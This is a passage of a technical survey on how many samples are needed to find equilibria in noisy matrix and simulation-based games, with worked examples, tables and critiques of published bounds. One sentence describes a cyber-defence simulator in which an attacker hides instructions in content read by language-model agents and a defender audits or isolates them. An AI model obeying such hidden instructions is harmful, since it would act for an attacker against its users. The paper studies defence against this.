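The ε inside the second logarithm comes from the horizon T. Since T is proportional to 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, ln(16T/δ) is of order log(1/(εδ)). A more accurate answer requires a longer horizon, so the union bound has to cover more rounds at which the test could fail.

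The fallback avoids this term, even though its use depends on the data. The estimates after T rounds are averages of exactly T samples, and their errors don't depend on how the algorithm would use them. If the estimates are accurate, the fallback answer is right, regardless of how the algorithm reached it.

Maiti and colleagues prove lower bounds with the same dependence on ε, Δmin and D, but with log(1/δ) throughout. A comparison of three games explains the term 1/(ε|D|). The first game has a mixed equilibrium. The second is a copy with η added to d and subtracted from a, and the third is a copy with the opposite changes. D is the same in all three games, but p* and q* both move by η/|D|, up in one copy and down in the other.

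The formula for the value implies that a pair (p, q) is ε-good in one of these games only if p or q is within √(ε/|D|) of its equilibrium value in that game. If η is slightly above 2√(ε|D|) and the gaps are large enough to keep all three equilibria mixed, p can be that close in at most one game, and the same holds for q. Every pair therefore fails in at least one of the three games. To be reliably right in all three, the players must tell the games apart, which takes on the order of log(1/δ)/η² samples, or log(1/δ)/(ε|D|).

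Two games would not be enough for this argument, because the players could combine the p* of one with the q* of the other, and that pair would have exactly the right value in both games.

The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by constants and by the extra logarithm from the union bound over rounds. The constants are too large to tell from the lower bounds whether that logarithm is necessary in a given experiment. As proved, the lower bounds are also vacuous when δ is 1/30 or more, which includes the usual 0.05.

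### The matching game at an accuracy of 0.01

Take the matching game with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and suppose for simplicity that the sample means equal the true means. The longest run is T ≈ 461,000 rounds. The two logarithms are

$$\ln\frac{16}\delta\approx5.8,\qquad\ln\frac{16T}\delta\approx18.8 .$$

With Δmin = 1, the test succeeds when the radius falls to 0.1, which takes 200 × 18.8 ≈ 3,800 samples. The refining phase adds 80 × 18.8/0.02 ≈ 75,200, for a total of about 79,000. This is roughly a sixth of T, so adapting to the game is worthwhile. If both phases could use the smaller logarithm, the total would be about 24,000, so the horizon term accounts for more than two thirds of the samples.

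The log(T/δ) factor's share grows slowly with the required accuracy. At ε = 0.001, the algorithm takes about 941,000 samples, compared with 232,000 under the smaller logarithm and 46 million for the fixed-sample fallback. A tenfold increase in accuracy raises the algorithm's advantage over the fallback from a factor of 6 to a factor of 49, and the horizon term offsets only part of this gain.

In the bidding game, D is only −1/6, but that doesn't matter because the equilibrium is pure and there is no refining phase. The test succeeds after about 8,500 samples, or 2,600 with the smaller logarithm. Most of these samples are unnecessary, because the ten-radius test estimates the gaps to within 20% and identifying a pure equilibrium requires only their signs. An estimated gap of two radii is enough to determine the sign, and the players would reach it after about 340 samples even with ln(16T/δ).

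### When stopping early is worth trying

The horizon term also affects which games allow the players to finish before T. The refining phase is shorter than T only if

$$|D|>10\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\ln(16T/\delta)}{\ln(16/\delta)} .$$

At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.33, but it would be 0.10 with the smaller logarithm. For a game with a mixed equilibrium and |D| = 0.2, the algorithm therefore uses all 461,000 samples per entry, although a refining phase based on the smaller logarithm would take about 231,000.

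This comparison leaves out the testing phase, which is long when the gaps are small. In a symmetric game with g on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, D = 2g and Δmin = g. The two phases together finish before T only if |D| is above about 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the smaller logarithm. When |D| is between 0.33 and 0.41, the players would do better to ignore the test and go straight to T.

At lower accuracy, even the matching game ends in the fallback. With ε = 0.1, T is about 4,600, but the refining phase would need about 5,700 samples. With the smaller logarithm, the two phases together would take 3,500 samples, so the players could stop early. The extra logarithm can therefore remove the entire benefit of adaptation in a short experiment, where that benefit is already small.

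### What tighter bounds would save

Maiti and colleagues use the plain union bound and do not work out what a tighter confidence sequence would give. The calculation is short because their proof needs only four confidence sequences, one for each entry, that hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ/2. An error probability of δ/8 for each sequence is enough.

Stitching needs a union bound over only about log₂T blocks instead of T rounds. Since log₂T is of order log(1/ε), the upper bound for early stopping becomes

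$$\max\left\{\frac1{\Delta_{\min}^2},\frac1{\varepsilon|D|}\right\}\log\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\delta .$$

This example uses the stitched bound of Howard and colleagues with δ/8 = 0.00625 in place of δ, and keeps the ten-radius test and the constant 80. When the bound's radius is written as √(2L/t), L ≈ 10.8 at the end of the testing phase and L ≈ 11.2 at the end of the refining phase, compared with 18.8 for the union bound. The table gives the resulting sample sizes for the matching game at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Its last column shows how large |D| must be for the refining phase to be shorter than T.

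| Confidence bounds | Testing | Refining | Total | Smallest useful \|D\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound over T rounds | 3,800 | 75,200 | 79,000 | 0.33 |
| Stitched | 2,200 | 44,900 | 47,100 | 0.20 |
| Normal mixture, ρ = 3,000 | 2,400 | 27,700 | 30,100 | 0.13 |
| Union bound for testing, fixed-time bound for refining | 3,900 | 25,800 | 29,700 | 0.11 |
| ln(16/δ) in both phases (not valid) | 1,150 | 23,100 | 24,200 | 0.10 |

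Stitching saves 40% of the samples and a tuned mixture saves 62%, but the method in the fourth row does slightly better using only Hoeffding's bound.

The testing phase alone determines N. Suppose the players compute their final estimates only from the N new samples and ignore the earlier ones. Once the testing phase is over, N is fixed and the new samples are independent of it, so a fixed-time bound applies. In the table, each of the two phases has an error of δ/4, which leaves δ/2 for the fallback as before. The refining phase then needs ln(32/δ) = 6.5 instead of 18.8. Li and Cheung's procedure for deciding whether any arm is good enough uses separate confirmation samples for a similar reason.

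With this change, log(1/(εδ)) multiplies only 1/Δmin², and the other term becomes log(1/δ)/(ε|D|), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The testing phase still needs bounds that hold at every round, since the data determine when it ends. Tighter bounds there would help mainly in games with small gaps.

The constant 80 has a larger effect than any of these changes. It makes the bound on the value error about ε/10, ten times stricter than necessary. The players could instead compute, at every round, the largest value error consistent with their intervals,

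$$\frac{4r_t^2\,(|\hat D|+4r_t)}{\hat D^2},$$

and stop when it is at most ε and the signs of the gaps are settled. In the matching game this rule stops after about 8,500 samples with the original union bound, and after about 3,200 with a normal mixture tuned to ρ = 500. Replacing the constant thus saves a factor of nine, and replacing the union bound saves a further factor of between two and three. Either way, the players need far more than the 110 samples after which the answer is usually good enough, because the intervals have to allow for all four estimates being off in the least favourable directions at once.

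### Finding strategies that are nearly optimal themselves

For an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player's error can hide behind the other's. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, summarize the corresponding result by Maiti and colleagues. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

$$\min\left\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\;\max\left\{\frac1{\Delta_{\min}^2},\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2D^2}\right\}\right\},$$

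where c depends on the game. Jiang and Zhang measure how much each player's strategy can lose against a best response, compared with the value of the game. This differs from the ε-Nash criterion by at most a factor of two in ε.

The term with c grows like 1/ε², so adaptation can no longer change the dependence on ε. It can still save a large factor in some games. Consider

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

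in which both players choose their first action with probability 0.9 and the value is 0.09. If the row player raises p from 0.90 to 0.91, the column player can respond with column 2 and cut the payment by 0.009. If the row player lowers p to 0.89, the best response is column 1, which cuts the payment by only 0.001. A row player who is unsure of p* should therefore aim slightly below the estimate, where mistakes are nine times less costly.

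In general, this shading reduces the possible loss from order r to order r · min(q*, 1 − q*). The column player can do the same, with p* in place of q*. Requiring both losses to be below ε gives a sample size proportional to c/(ε²D²), where √c is the larger of

$$\min\{|a-c|,\,|b-d|\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min\{|a-b|,\,|c-d|\} .$$

In game C, c/D² is 0.01. For ε = 0.01, both terms inside the maximum equal 100, while 1/ε² is 10,000. In the matching game, c/D² is 1/4, so the players can improve on the fallback by at most a constant factor.

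The horizon term enters in the same way as for ε-good solutions. Stopping early requires intervals that hold at every round, which gives a factor of log(1/(εδ)), while the fallback at T gives log(1/δ). The horizon term therefore has little effect on the matching game's players if they want an ε-Nash equilibrium, but only because they have little reason to stop early.

In *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2025) determine the exact constant in front of log(1/δ) as δ approaches zero. They treat the search for an ε-Nash equilibrium as a generalization of best-arm identification in which infinitely many answers may be correct. They calculate the constant the way Garivier and Kaufmann calculate T*, but for whichever correct answer is easiest to confirm.

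For the matching game with normal noise of variance 1, the easiest answer to confirm is that each player chooses either action with probability 1/2. This pair of strategies stops being an ε-Nash equilibrium when, for example, both entries in row 1 rise by slightly more than ε and both entries in row 2 fall by the same amount. With equal sampling, each sample contributes ε²/2 to the evidence against this alternative, so the leading term is (2/ε²) ln(1/δ). At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 60,000 samples in all, or 15,000 per entry, while the simple method needs 27 times as many.

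Reaching that constant requires a new sampling rule. When several answers are equally easy to confirm, small fluctuations in the estimates can make Track-and-Stop switch between them forever, so its samples never converge to the right proportions for any one answer. Poiani and colleagues propose a rule that chooses a sequence of answers that converges. As with Track-and-Stop, the horizon term vanishes in the limit. Poiani and colleagues note that the procedure is not computationally efficient, and the result gives no sample size for a fixed δ such as 0.05.

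A rate of 1/ε for the strategies themselves is possible under a weaker guarantee. Jiang and Zhang ask only that the estimated strategies have small bias, meaning that their average over many repetitions of the experiment is within ε of an equilibrium. Errors of order 1/√n in the estimate of p* largely cancel in this average, because the noise pushes the estimate up as much as down on average. Products of errors in the formula for p* leave a bias of order 1/n. Their algorithm achieves a bias of ε with on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) samples when the game's constants are fixed. A single run can still miss by much more than ε, so players who will use the strategies once need the ε-Nash guarantee. Jiang and Zhang point out that obtaining it from their method would take several runs.

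## What changes in larger games and in games known only by simulation?

In a 2×2 game, the players can feasibly sample every entry. A game with n rows and m columns has nm entries, and sampling them all may be impractical when each sample is a long simulation. In these larger games, the union bound has to cover many payoffs as well as many rounds, and the payoffs often contribute more to the logarithm than the rounds do.

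### The difficulty of finding a pure equilibrium

A pure equilibrium of a matrix game is an entry that is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. Suppose the game has exactly one, in row i\* and column j\*, with payoff v, and that no other entry in that row or column equals v. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, measure the difficulty of finding it by

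$$H_1=\sum_{i\ne i_*}\frac1{(v-A_{i,j_*})^2}+\sum_{j\ne j_*}\frac1{(A_{i_*,j}-v)^2}.$$

H₁ includes only the n + m − 2 other entries in the equilibrium's own row and column. If any of them were on the other side of v, the equilibrium entry would no longer be an equilibrium, so the players have to check each one. The rest of the table has no effect on whether this entry is an equilibrium. In the bidding game, the two gaps are 2/3 and 5/6, so H₁ = 2.25 + 1.44 = 3.69. With a single column, H₁ is the sum H from best-arm identification.

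Yichi Zhou, Jialian Li and Jun Zhu proved in 2017 that every δ-correct procedure needs on the order of H₁ log(1/δ) samples. They also gave an algorithm based on LUCB that needs on the order of H₁ log(H₁/δ) samples, plus a term proportional to nm. The log H₁ is the usual horizon term, since the experiment lasts roughly H₁ rounds. The nm term can be far larger. If all the gaps are constants, a game with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a lower bound of order 2,000 and an upper bound of order 1,000,000.

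### Halving the table

To avoid the nm term, a procedure has to find the right row and column without sampling the whole table. The algorithm of Maiti and colleagues repeatedly discards half of the remaining rows or half of the remaining columns, whichever are more numerous. It starts from a guess Δ of the typical gap, which they define as

$$\Delta_g=\sqrt{\frac{n+m-2}{H_1}} .$$

When it is the rows' turn, the algorithm samples a few random entries from each remaining column to estimate a value between the column's median and its upper quartile. The number of entries it needs doesn't depend on the column's length. It then picks the column with the lowest estimate, samples every entry in it, and discards the half of the rows with the lowest entries in that column.

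The equilibrium row survives this step. In column j\*, at most about a quarter of the remaining entries can be very close to v, because any more small gaps would by themselves contribute more than the total H₁. The median of column j\* is therefore clearly below v. The chosen column's median is at least as low, up to estimation error, so at least half of its entries are also clearly below v. The equilibrium row's entry in that column is at least v, since v is the lowest entry in its row, so it ranks in the upper half.

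The algorithm fixes the number of samples for each stage before the stage begins, so Hoeffding's fixed-time bound applies without a union bound over rounds. As fewer rows remain, the algorithm has to measure them more accurately. These two effects cancel, so every stage takes about a constant times (n + m − 2) log(nm/δ)/Δ² samples. There are about log₂(nm) stages, which accounts for the additional factor of log(nm).

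The right guess is unknown, so the algorithm tries Δ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and gives the tth guess an error of δ/(4t²). After each guess it checks the proposed entry by running a best-arm procedure on its column and another on its row, with a cap on the number of samples. It reaches a small enough guess after about log₂(1/Δ_g) attempts. The union bound covers only these attempts, so it adds a multiple of log log(1/Δ_g) to the logarithm. Since the number of samples quadruples from one guess to the next, the last attempt accounts for most of the total:

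$$c_0\,H_1\,\log\frac{nm\log H_1}{\delta}\,\log(nm).$$

If the game has no pure equilibrium, the check keeps rejecting and the algorithm is likely to run forever.

Replacing log H₁ with log log H₁ matters little in large games, because the new logarithm also contains nm. With 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, the new logarithm is smaller than ln(H₁/δ) only if the typical gap is below about 0.011. Even then, the factor ln(nm), about 14, multiplies the whole sample size. The main gain comes instead from removing the nm term. The proved constants are also very large. Estimating one column's middle value to accuracy ε with error probability δ takes about 131,000 ln(1/δ)/ε² samples.

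### Tests on games with a misleading second-best row

Maiti and colleagues call these estimates wasteful and replace them with a more aggressive procedure in their experiments. They also give every method a fixed budget, so the results measure how well the methods choose what to sample but don't test a stopping rule.

The test games are dueling bandits, in which each sample compares two of d arms and returns the winner. One arm beats every other arm more than half the time, so the table of winning probabilities has a pure equilibrium at that arm. In one game, the best arm beats the runner-up 55% of the time and each of the others 60% of the time. The runner-up beats all the others every time, so its average win rate is higher than the best arm's.

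With 32 arms and a budget of 170,000 samples, uniform sampling found the best arm in 99 of 300 trials and the LUCB-style algorithm in 121. Exp3-IX, a self-play method in which two reward-maximising learners play against each other, succeeded in 282. With 128 arms and a correspondingly larger budget, it succeeded in only 150. The halving algorithm was still nearly perfect with 1,024 arms and a budget of about five samples per entry. Its closest competitor, the self-play method Tsallis-INF, became less accurate as the best arm's advantage over the runner-up fell from 10 percentage points to 1.25.

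### Learning a whole game from a simulator

In many games, nobody can write down the payoffs. Analysts of trading contests, network defence or strategy video games instead have a program that simulates a strategy profile (one strategy for each player) and returns a noisy payoff for each player. They simulate profiles repeatedly, average the results, and solve the estimated game.

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, call the estimated game a uniform ε-approximation if every player's payoff in every profile is within ε of its true value. By the argument used for 2×2 games, every equilibrium of the true game is then a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, and every 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is a 4ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game. An analyst can therefore find all the equilibria approximately, which matters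 for questions such as how bad the worst outcome could be.

Their simplest method, global sampling, extends the fixed-sample method for 2×2 games and simulates every profile m times. Let |I| be the number of payoffs, which is the number of players times the number of profiles, and let c be the width of the range in which a sampled payoff can lie. Hoeffding's bound and a union bound over the payoffs give

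$$\varepsilon=c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|I|/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The union bound over payoffs can be loose if the payoffs rise and fall together, for example because the same simulated weather affects everyone. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues offer an alternative based on Rademacher averages, which estimate from the data how large the biggest error is likely to be. But its constants are larger, and at δ = 0.1 it can give a tighter bound only in games with more than 50 million payoffs.

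### Progressive sampling with pruning

Global sampling simulates unpromising profiles as often as promising ones. In progressive sampling, the analyst checks the estimates a few times along the way and stops simulating profiles that no longer matter. When looking for pure equilibria, the analyst can drop any profile from which a player could clearly gain by deviating. Mixed equilibria need a stricter test, because a strategy that does badly in one profile may still be part of a mixed equilibrium.

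The data now decide which profiles get more simulations, so the error bounds have to hold at every scheduled look. With T looks, each payoff gets an error of δ/(|I|T) per look, and the logarithm becomes

$$\ln\frac{2|I|T}{\delta}=\ln\frac2\delta+\ln|I|+\ln T .$$

A two-player game with 40 strategies per player has 1,600 profiles and 3,200 payoffs. For δ = 0.05 and a target error of one hundredth of the payoff range, the number of simulations Hoeffding's bound requires per profile is 5,000 times the logarithmic factor.

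| Looks | ln(2/δ) | ln of payoffs | ln T | Simulations per profile without pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned look | 3.7 | 8.1 | 0 | 58,800 |
| Ten looks, each at twice the last sample size | 3.7 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 70,300 |
| Every round | 3.7 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 117,200 |

With ten looks, the payoffs account for 57% of the logarithm and time for 16%. Time would contribute more than the payoffs only with more than 3,200 looks. The ten looks increase the largest possible sample size by a fifth, so pruning is worthwhile only if it saves more than that.

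How the error probability δ is divided among looks matters if the schedule has no last look. For such schedules, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues propose doubling the sample size at each look and shrinking the shares of δ geometrically. If each share is half the previous one, the tenth look adds 10 ln 2, or 6.9, to the logarithm in the bound. This term grows as fast as the logarithm of the sample size, so the benefit of looking only at doublings is lost. Shares proportional to 1/t², where t is the look number, would add 5.1 at the tenth look, and the added term would grow only as 2 ln t.

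Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022) point out in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* that choosing T involves the same tradeoff as spacing the looks in a two-arm experiment, except that each look is used to prune profiles rather than to decide whether to stop.

### How much pruning saves

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues compared pruning with global sampling on 200 random games, using the same total number of samples for each. In games with 324 or 1,024 payoffs, pruning consistently gave smaller errors. In games with 8 or 24 payoffs, global sampling was slightly better at small errors, because there was little to prune and the extra interim checks still widened the bounds.

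A profile can also be dropped once its payoffs are estimated accurately enough. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, use error bounds that adapt to each payoff's variance, so low-variance payoffs need fewer simulations. They found that the number of simulations saved depends strongly on how the variances are distributed.

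Mishra and colleagues combined this rule with the pruning of unattractive profiles and tested it on random zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player, at δ = 0.05. Compared with stopping only when a payoff was accurate enough, their method for pure equilibria needed over 50% fewer simulations at small target errors, and their method for mixed equilibria needed over 40% fewer. Versions that pruned unattractive profiles but used one common error bound for all payoffs needed more simulations than the baseline. The average noise variance in these games is about 15, while the payoff range would allow a variance of up to 144. Adapting to the variance therefore offers a much larger saving than removing the 16% of the logarithm that comes from time.

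Pruning can also fail because of the rule for dropping profiles, even when every confidence bound holds. In 2020, three of the researchers behind global sampling claimed that their pruning rule preserved the guarantee for approximate equilibria. Mishra and colleagues give a counterexample with a target error of 0.2, in which one player chooses between strategies with true payoffs of 2 and 1. The rule drops the worse strategy early, when its rough estimate is 1.45. The better strategy's estimate later settles at 1.8, only 0.35 higher, so the worse strategy passes as a 0.4-Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, although the player would actually gain 1 by switching. Requiring a larger margin before dropping a profile fixes the problem.

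### Cyber-defence games with a small budget

All these methods assume that the analyst can simulate every profile many times. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, study games where this is impractical. An attacker and a defender each have a pool of strategies, which grows as a learning algorithm trains new responses to the opponent's current mixture. Each new strategy adds a row or column of payoffs, and each payoff requires many runs of a network simulator. In one of their simulators, the hosts are language-model agents. The attacker hides instructions in content they read, and the defender can audit, reprompt, reset or isolate the agents.

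Their method simulates only a few payoffs and predicts the rest with a model trained on all earlier simulations. It chooses payoffs that the equilibrium seems to depend on and for which the model's predictions are uncertain. A uniform approximation guarantee is not very informative about such an estimate, since the largest error is probably in a payoff that the method skips by design.

Lanier and colleagues therefore weight each error by how often the opponent plays the strategy concerned. Let E be the table of errors in the defender's payoffs, estimated minus true, and let (p, q) be an equilibrium of the estimated game. The defender's possible gain from deviating in the true game is at most

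$$\max_i\,(-Eq)_i+p^{\top}Eq\;\le\;2\max_i\sum_j q_j\,|E_{ij}|\;\le\;2\max_{i,j}|E_{ij}| .$$

The last expression is the usual bound. The middle one ignores errors in columns that the attacker never plays. The first also ignores overestimates of a deviation's payoff and underestimates of the equilibrium payoff, which are harmless.

To check an equilibrium, the analyst thus needs the payoffs of every defender strategy against each attacker strategy in use, and of every attacker strategy against each defender strategy in use. With 21 strategies per side, this means 80 of the 441 profiles if each side uses two strategies, and 360 if each uses 12. A pure equilibrium requires only one row and one column, the same entries that determine H₁.

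On three synthetic games, the first expression was four to six times smaller than the usual bound. Over 240 runs, it overestimated the actual gain from deviating by a median factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the usual bound, but computing it requires the true payoffs. None of Lanier and colleagues' bounds is both four to six times tighter and computable without the true payoffs, although they conclude that their bounds have both properties. The bound that uses only simulated data assigns each missing deviation payoff its highest possible value. At four simulations per profile, it averaged about 0.94 on two of the games and 0.52 on the third. Payoffs in these games lie between 0 and 1, and the actual gains from deviating were between 0.02 and 0.06.

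The equilibria were good given the resources used to find them. The table shows the largest gain from deviating, measured after twelve rounds of growing the pools and averaged over 16 runs. In the first game, payoffs follow a simple pattern that the model can learn, and in the second, two players distribute soldiers over three fields.

| Method | Simulations | Simple pattern | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
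| Lanier and colleagues | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Search for the profile with the least regret | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Uniform sampling | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Progressive sampling with pruning | 256 | 0.223 | 0.627 |
| Every profile | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Progressive sampling did not improve because it could not prune any profiles. At the final pool size, the budget for one round covered about ten payoff evaluations in total, while one of the published schedules begins with 294 samples for every profile. In a separate test, the mixed-equilibrium method of Mishra and colleagues began to prune only when the budget was 100 times the size of the table, and then it dropped 0.5% of the payoffs in one game and 6.1% in the other. Pruning can halve a very large number of simulations, but it doesn't help when the budget is too small for the initial samples.

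On two cyber-defence simulators, including the one with language-model agents, the new method also found the least exploitable equilibria at the smallest budgets. On a third, where the noise was much larger than the differences between strategies, all the methods that sampled any payoffs did about equally well.

### A radius that is not valid at all times

The method chooses what to simulate from earlier results, so Lanier and colleagues want bounds that hold at any number of simulations. For noise of scale σ and pools of n_D and n_A strategies, they use the radius

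$$\zeta(m,\delta)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(\ln\frac{4n_Dn_A}\delta+\ln\log_2(2m)\right)}$$

after m simulations of a profile. There are 2n_Dn_A payoffs, so each has a permitted error of δ′ = δ/(2n_Dn_A). The proof in the appendix states that a payoff's sample mean stays within this radius at every m ≥ 1 with probability at least 1 − δ′. It attributes the bound to the stitching method of Howard and colleagues without deriving it.

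Adding ln log₂(2m) only once is too little. At m = 2ᵏ, log₂(2m) equals k + 1, so Hoeffding's bound gives an error probability of up to δ′/(k + 1) at that moment. Summed over the doublings, this is

$$\delta'\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\cdots\right),$$

which is infinite. The shares in Howard and colleagues' own stitched bound shrink faster and have a finite sum.

The union bound diverges, so this proof fails. That alone would not make the claim false, because a union bound can be loose, but the claim is also false. The radius corresponds to a boundary of the form √(2m(ln ln m + constant)) for the sum, and normal noise eventually crosses that boundary with probability one. The same is true of the unproved threshold ln((1 + ln t)/δ) for best-arm identification.

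The appendix sets no cap on m that would avoid this. One of its later theorems lets m grow without limit on the event that all the bounds hold, an event with probability zero when the noise is normal. The theorem's conclusion, that the error shrinks to the error left by the equilibrium solver, still follows with a valid radius.

A weaker claim holds if the sample size m is capped. Lanier and colleagues consider m up to about 512, and up to that point the error shares at the doublings add up to 2.9δ′. With 21 strategies per side and δ = 0.05, using one sloping line per block to cover the sample sizes in between brings the total to about 3.4δ′, so the guarantee holds with probability 83% instead of 95%. A cap of one million would raise the sum at the doublings only to 3.6δ′. If the noise is normal, the original claim is probably true up to m = 512 because Hoeffding's bound is loose, but the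 theorem assumes only sub-Gaussian noise.

A correct bound does not require many more simulations. To certify that no player can gain more than 0.05 in the game with 80 relevant profiles, the stated radius requires 408 simulations of each when σ = 0.1. The stitched bound of Howard and colleagues requires about 493, which is 21% more. If every simulated profile gets the same number of simulations, chosen in advance, about 335 of each are enough, because Hoeffding's bound with a union bound over all the profiles is then valid however the method selects them.

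## Why does log T remain when players must earn reward while learning?

In best-arm identification, a sample of a bad arm costs no more than a sample of a good one. A doctor who compares treatments while treating patients is in a different position, because every patient who gets the worse treatment is a loss. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, review both problems side by side. For the doctor's problem, the usual measure is the regret, which is the expected reward lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the best arm:

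$$R(T)=T\mu_1-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t=\sum_{i=2}^{K}\Delta_i\,\mathbb E[N_i(T)],$$

where Nᵢ(T) is the number of times arm i is chosen. Here T is the number of rounds in which rewards count.

### Choosing the error probability

In identification, δ is given. Someone who minimises regret has to choose it, and a wrong answer can cost reward in every remaining round. Take two normal arms with variance 1 and gap Δ. Suppose the experimenter samples them equally until the evidence for one reaches ln(1/δ), and then uses that arm for the rest of the T rounds. Ignoring the horizon term for now, the regret is about

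$$\frac4\Delta\ln\frac1\delta+\delta\,T\Delta .$$

For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this gives the following figures.

| δ | Lost while comparing | Expected loss from a wrong choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 120 | 5,000 | 5,120 |
| 0.0004 | 313 | 40 | 353 |
| 0.000001 | 553 | 0.1 | 553 |

The best choice of δ is 4/(TΔ²), shown in the middle row. For any fixed gap Δ, this δ is proportional to 1/T, so ln(1/δ) equals ln T plus a constant. An experimenter who doesn't know the gap can set δ = 1/T, which keeps the expected loss from a wrong choice below Δ.

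If T is unknown too, the error probability can shrink as the experiment goes on. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) uses δ(t) = α/t. Failures then add regret proportional to α log T, and exploration adds regret proportional to log(T/α), so the two are of the same order. The best α is proportional to 1/log T, which adds only a log log T term to the exploration regret.

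### Lai and Robbins's lower bound

A rule that never commits to an arm and never computes a confidence bound might seem able to avoid this logarithm. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that it can't. They considered strategies whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem in the class. Kaufmann and Garivier call such strategies uniformly efficient. For each inferior arm a, they satisfy

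$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb E[N_a(T)]}{\ln T}\ge\frac1{d(\mu_a,\mu_1)},$$

where d is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For normal rewards with variance 1, the regret must therefore grow at least like the sum of (2/Δᵢ) ln T over the inferior arms.

Kaufmann and Garivier give a short proof using the same change of means that yields the lower bound for identification. They raise the mean of arm a to μ₁ + ε, making it the best arm, and leave the other arms unchanged. Let E be the event that the strategy chooses arm a fewer than T/2 times. Under the original means, E is almost certain. Under the altered means, whenever E occurs, the strategy chooses worse arms at least T/2 times and loses at least ε each time. A uniformly efficient strategy must keep its regret below any power of T, so the probability of E under the altered means can be at most about 1/T, up to an arbitrarily small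 power of T. The strategy must therefore collect enough data to distinguish the two sets of means with an error probability of about 1/T. Only samples of arm a help, and it takes about ln T/d(μₐ, μ₁) of them. So a uniformly efficient strategy behaves like a test with δ ≈ 1/T, even if it wasn't designed as one.

The logarithmic bound depends on the condition on the strategy. Always choosing arm 1 gives zero regret when arm 1 is the best, but linear regret otherwise. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui, 2011) shows that the bound can also fail for less extreme strategies if they need only be Hannan consistent, meaning that their regret per round tends to zero.

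### How much tighter bounds over time can save

Lai and Robbins also introduced the idea of choosing the arm with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). Suppose the bound after n samples is the sample mean plus √(2γ/n). The rule largely stops choosing an inferior arm after about 2γ/Δ² samples of it, so that arm adds about 2γ/Δ to the regret.

The value of γ depends on how the proof handles the random number of samples. With a union bound, the probability that the bound fails at round t is at most te^(−γ). Reducing this to 1/t needs γ = 2 ln t, with one ln t for the union bound and one for the 1/t failure probability. With stitching, the probability is at most e⌈γ ln t⌉e^(−γ), and γ only has to be about ln t + 2 ln ln t. At a million rounds, γ is 27.6 with the union bound and 20.5 with stitching, while ln t is 13.8.

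As t grows, stitching halves the leading term of the regret, from (4/Δ) ln T to (2/Δ) ln T. This matches the Lai–Robbins constant for normal rewards, so the leading term cannot be improved further. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) proves regret bounds for upper-confidence rules that match this constant.

There is one kind of guarantee from which the logarithm does disappear. Putting the best δ into the two-arm formula gives

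$$\frac4\Delta\left(1+\ln\frac{T\Delta^2}{4}\right).$$

For a fixed gap, the regret grows like ln T. But the gap that maximizes regret at each T is about 3.3/√T, where the logarithm is 1 and the regret is about 2.4√T. Using δ = 1/T throughout would instead give worst-case regret of order √(T log T).

The experimenter doesn't know the gap, but can let the error probability depend on the number of samples, because a small gap matters only after many samples. *An Optimal Policy for Dynamic Assortment Planning Under Uncapacitated Multinomial Logit Models* (2018) does this for a shop that learns which products to display. It replaces a fixed error level of 1/T² with one that grows as data accumulate, since a later failure leaves fewer rounds in which to lose reward. This improves the worst-case regret to order √T. The idea comes from MOSS, an earlier bandit algorithm. The result is consistent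 with Lai and Robbins, whose bound holds for each fixed problem as T grows.

### Nash regret

In a repeated matrix game, the reward also depends on an opponent, who may know the table and the row player's current strategy. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, compare the row player's total reward with the value V\* of the game:

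$$R_{\text{Nash}}(T)=TV^*-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T r_t .$$

A matrix game with a single column is a bandit problem, so Lai and Robbins's log T lower bound on regret applies to any algorithm that does well on every matrix.

Another common measure, external regret, compares the row player with the best single row in hindsight. It is at least as large as the Nash regret. In any 2×2 game with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, a suitable opponent can make it grow like √T even if the row player knows the table exactly, because the opponent is unpredictable. Maiti and colleagues argue that external regret is a poor guide to what self-interested players want. In rock-paper-scissors, they construct an opponent who inflicts external regret of order √T but gives up reward proportional to T to do so.

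### Why the estimated equilibrium loses √T

In a 2×2 game with a mixed equilibrium, a player who estimates the table and plays its equilibrium has expected payoff V\* + D(p − p\*)(q − q\*). After t rounds, p is typically off by an amount of order 1/√t, and an opponent who best responds moves q as far from q\* as possible in the direction that lowers the player's payoff. The player then loses an amount of order 1/√t in each round, which adds up to Nash regret of order √T.

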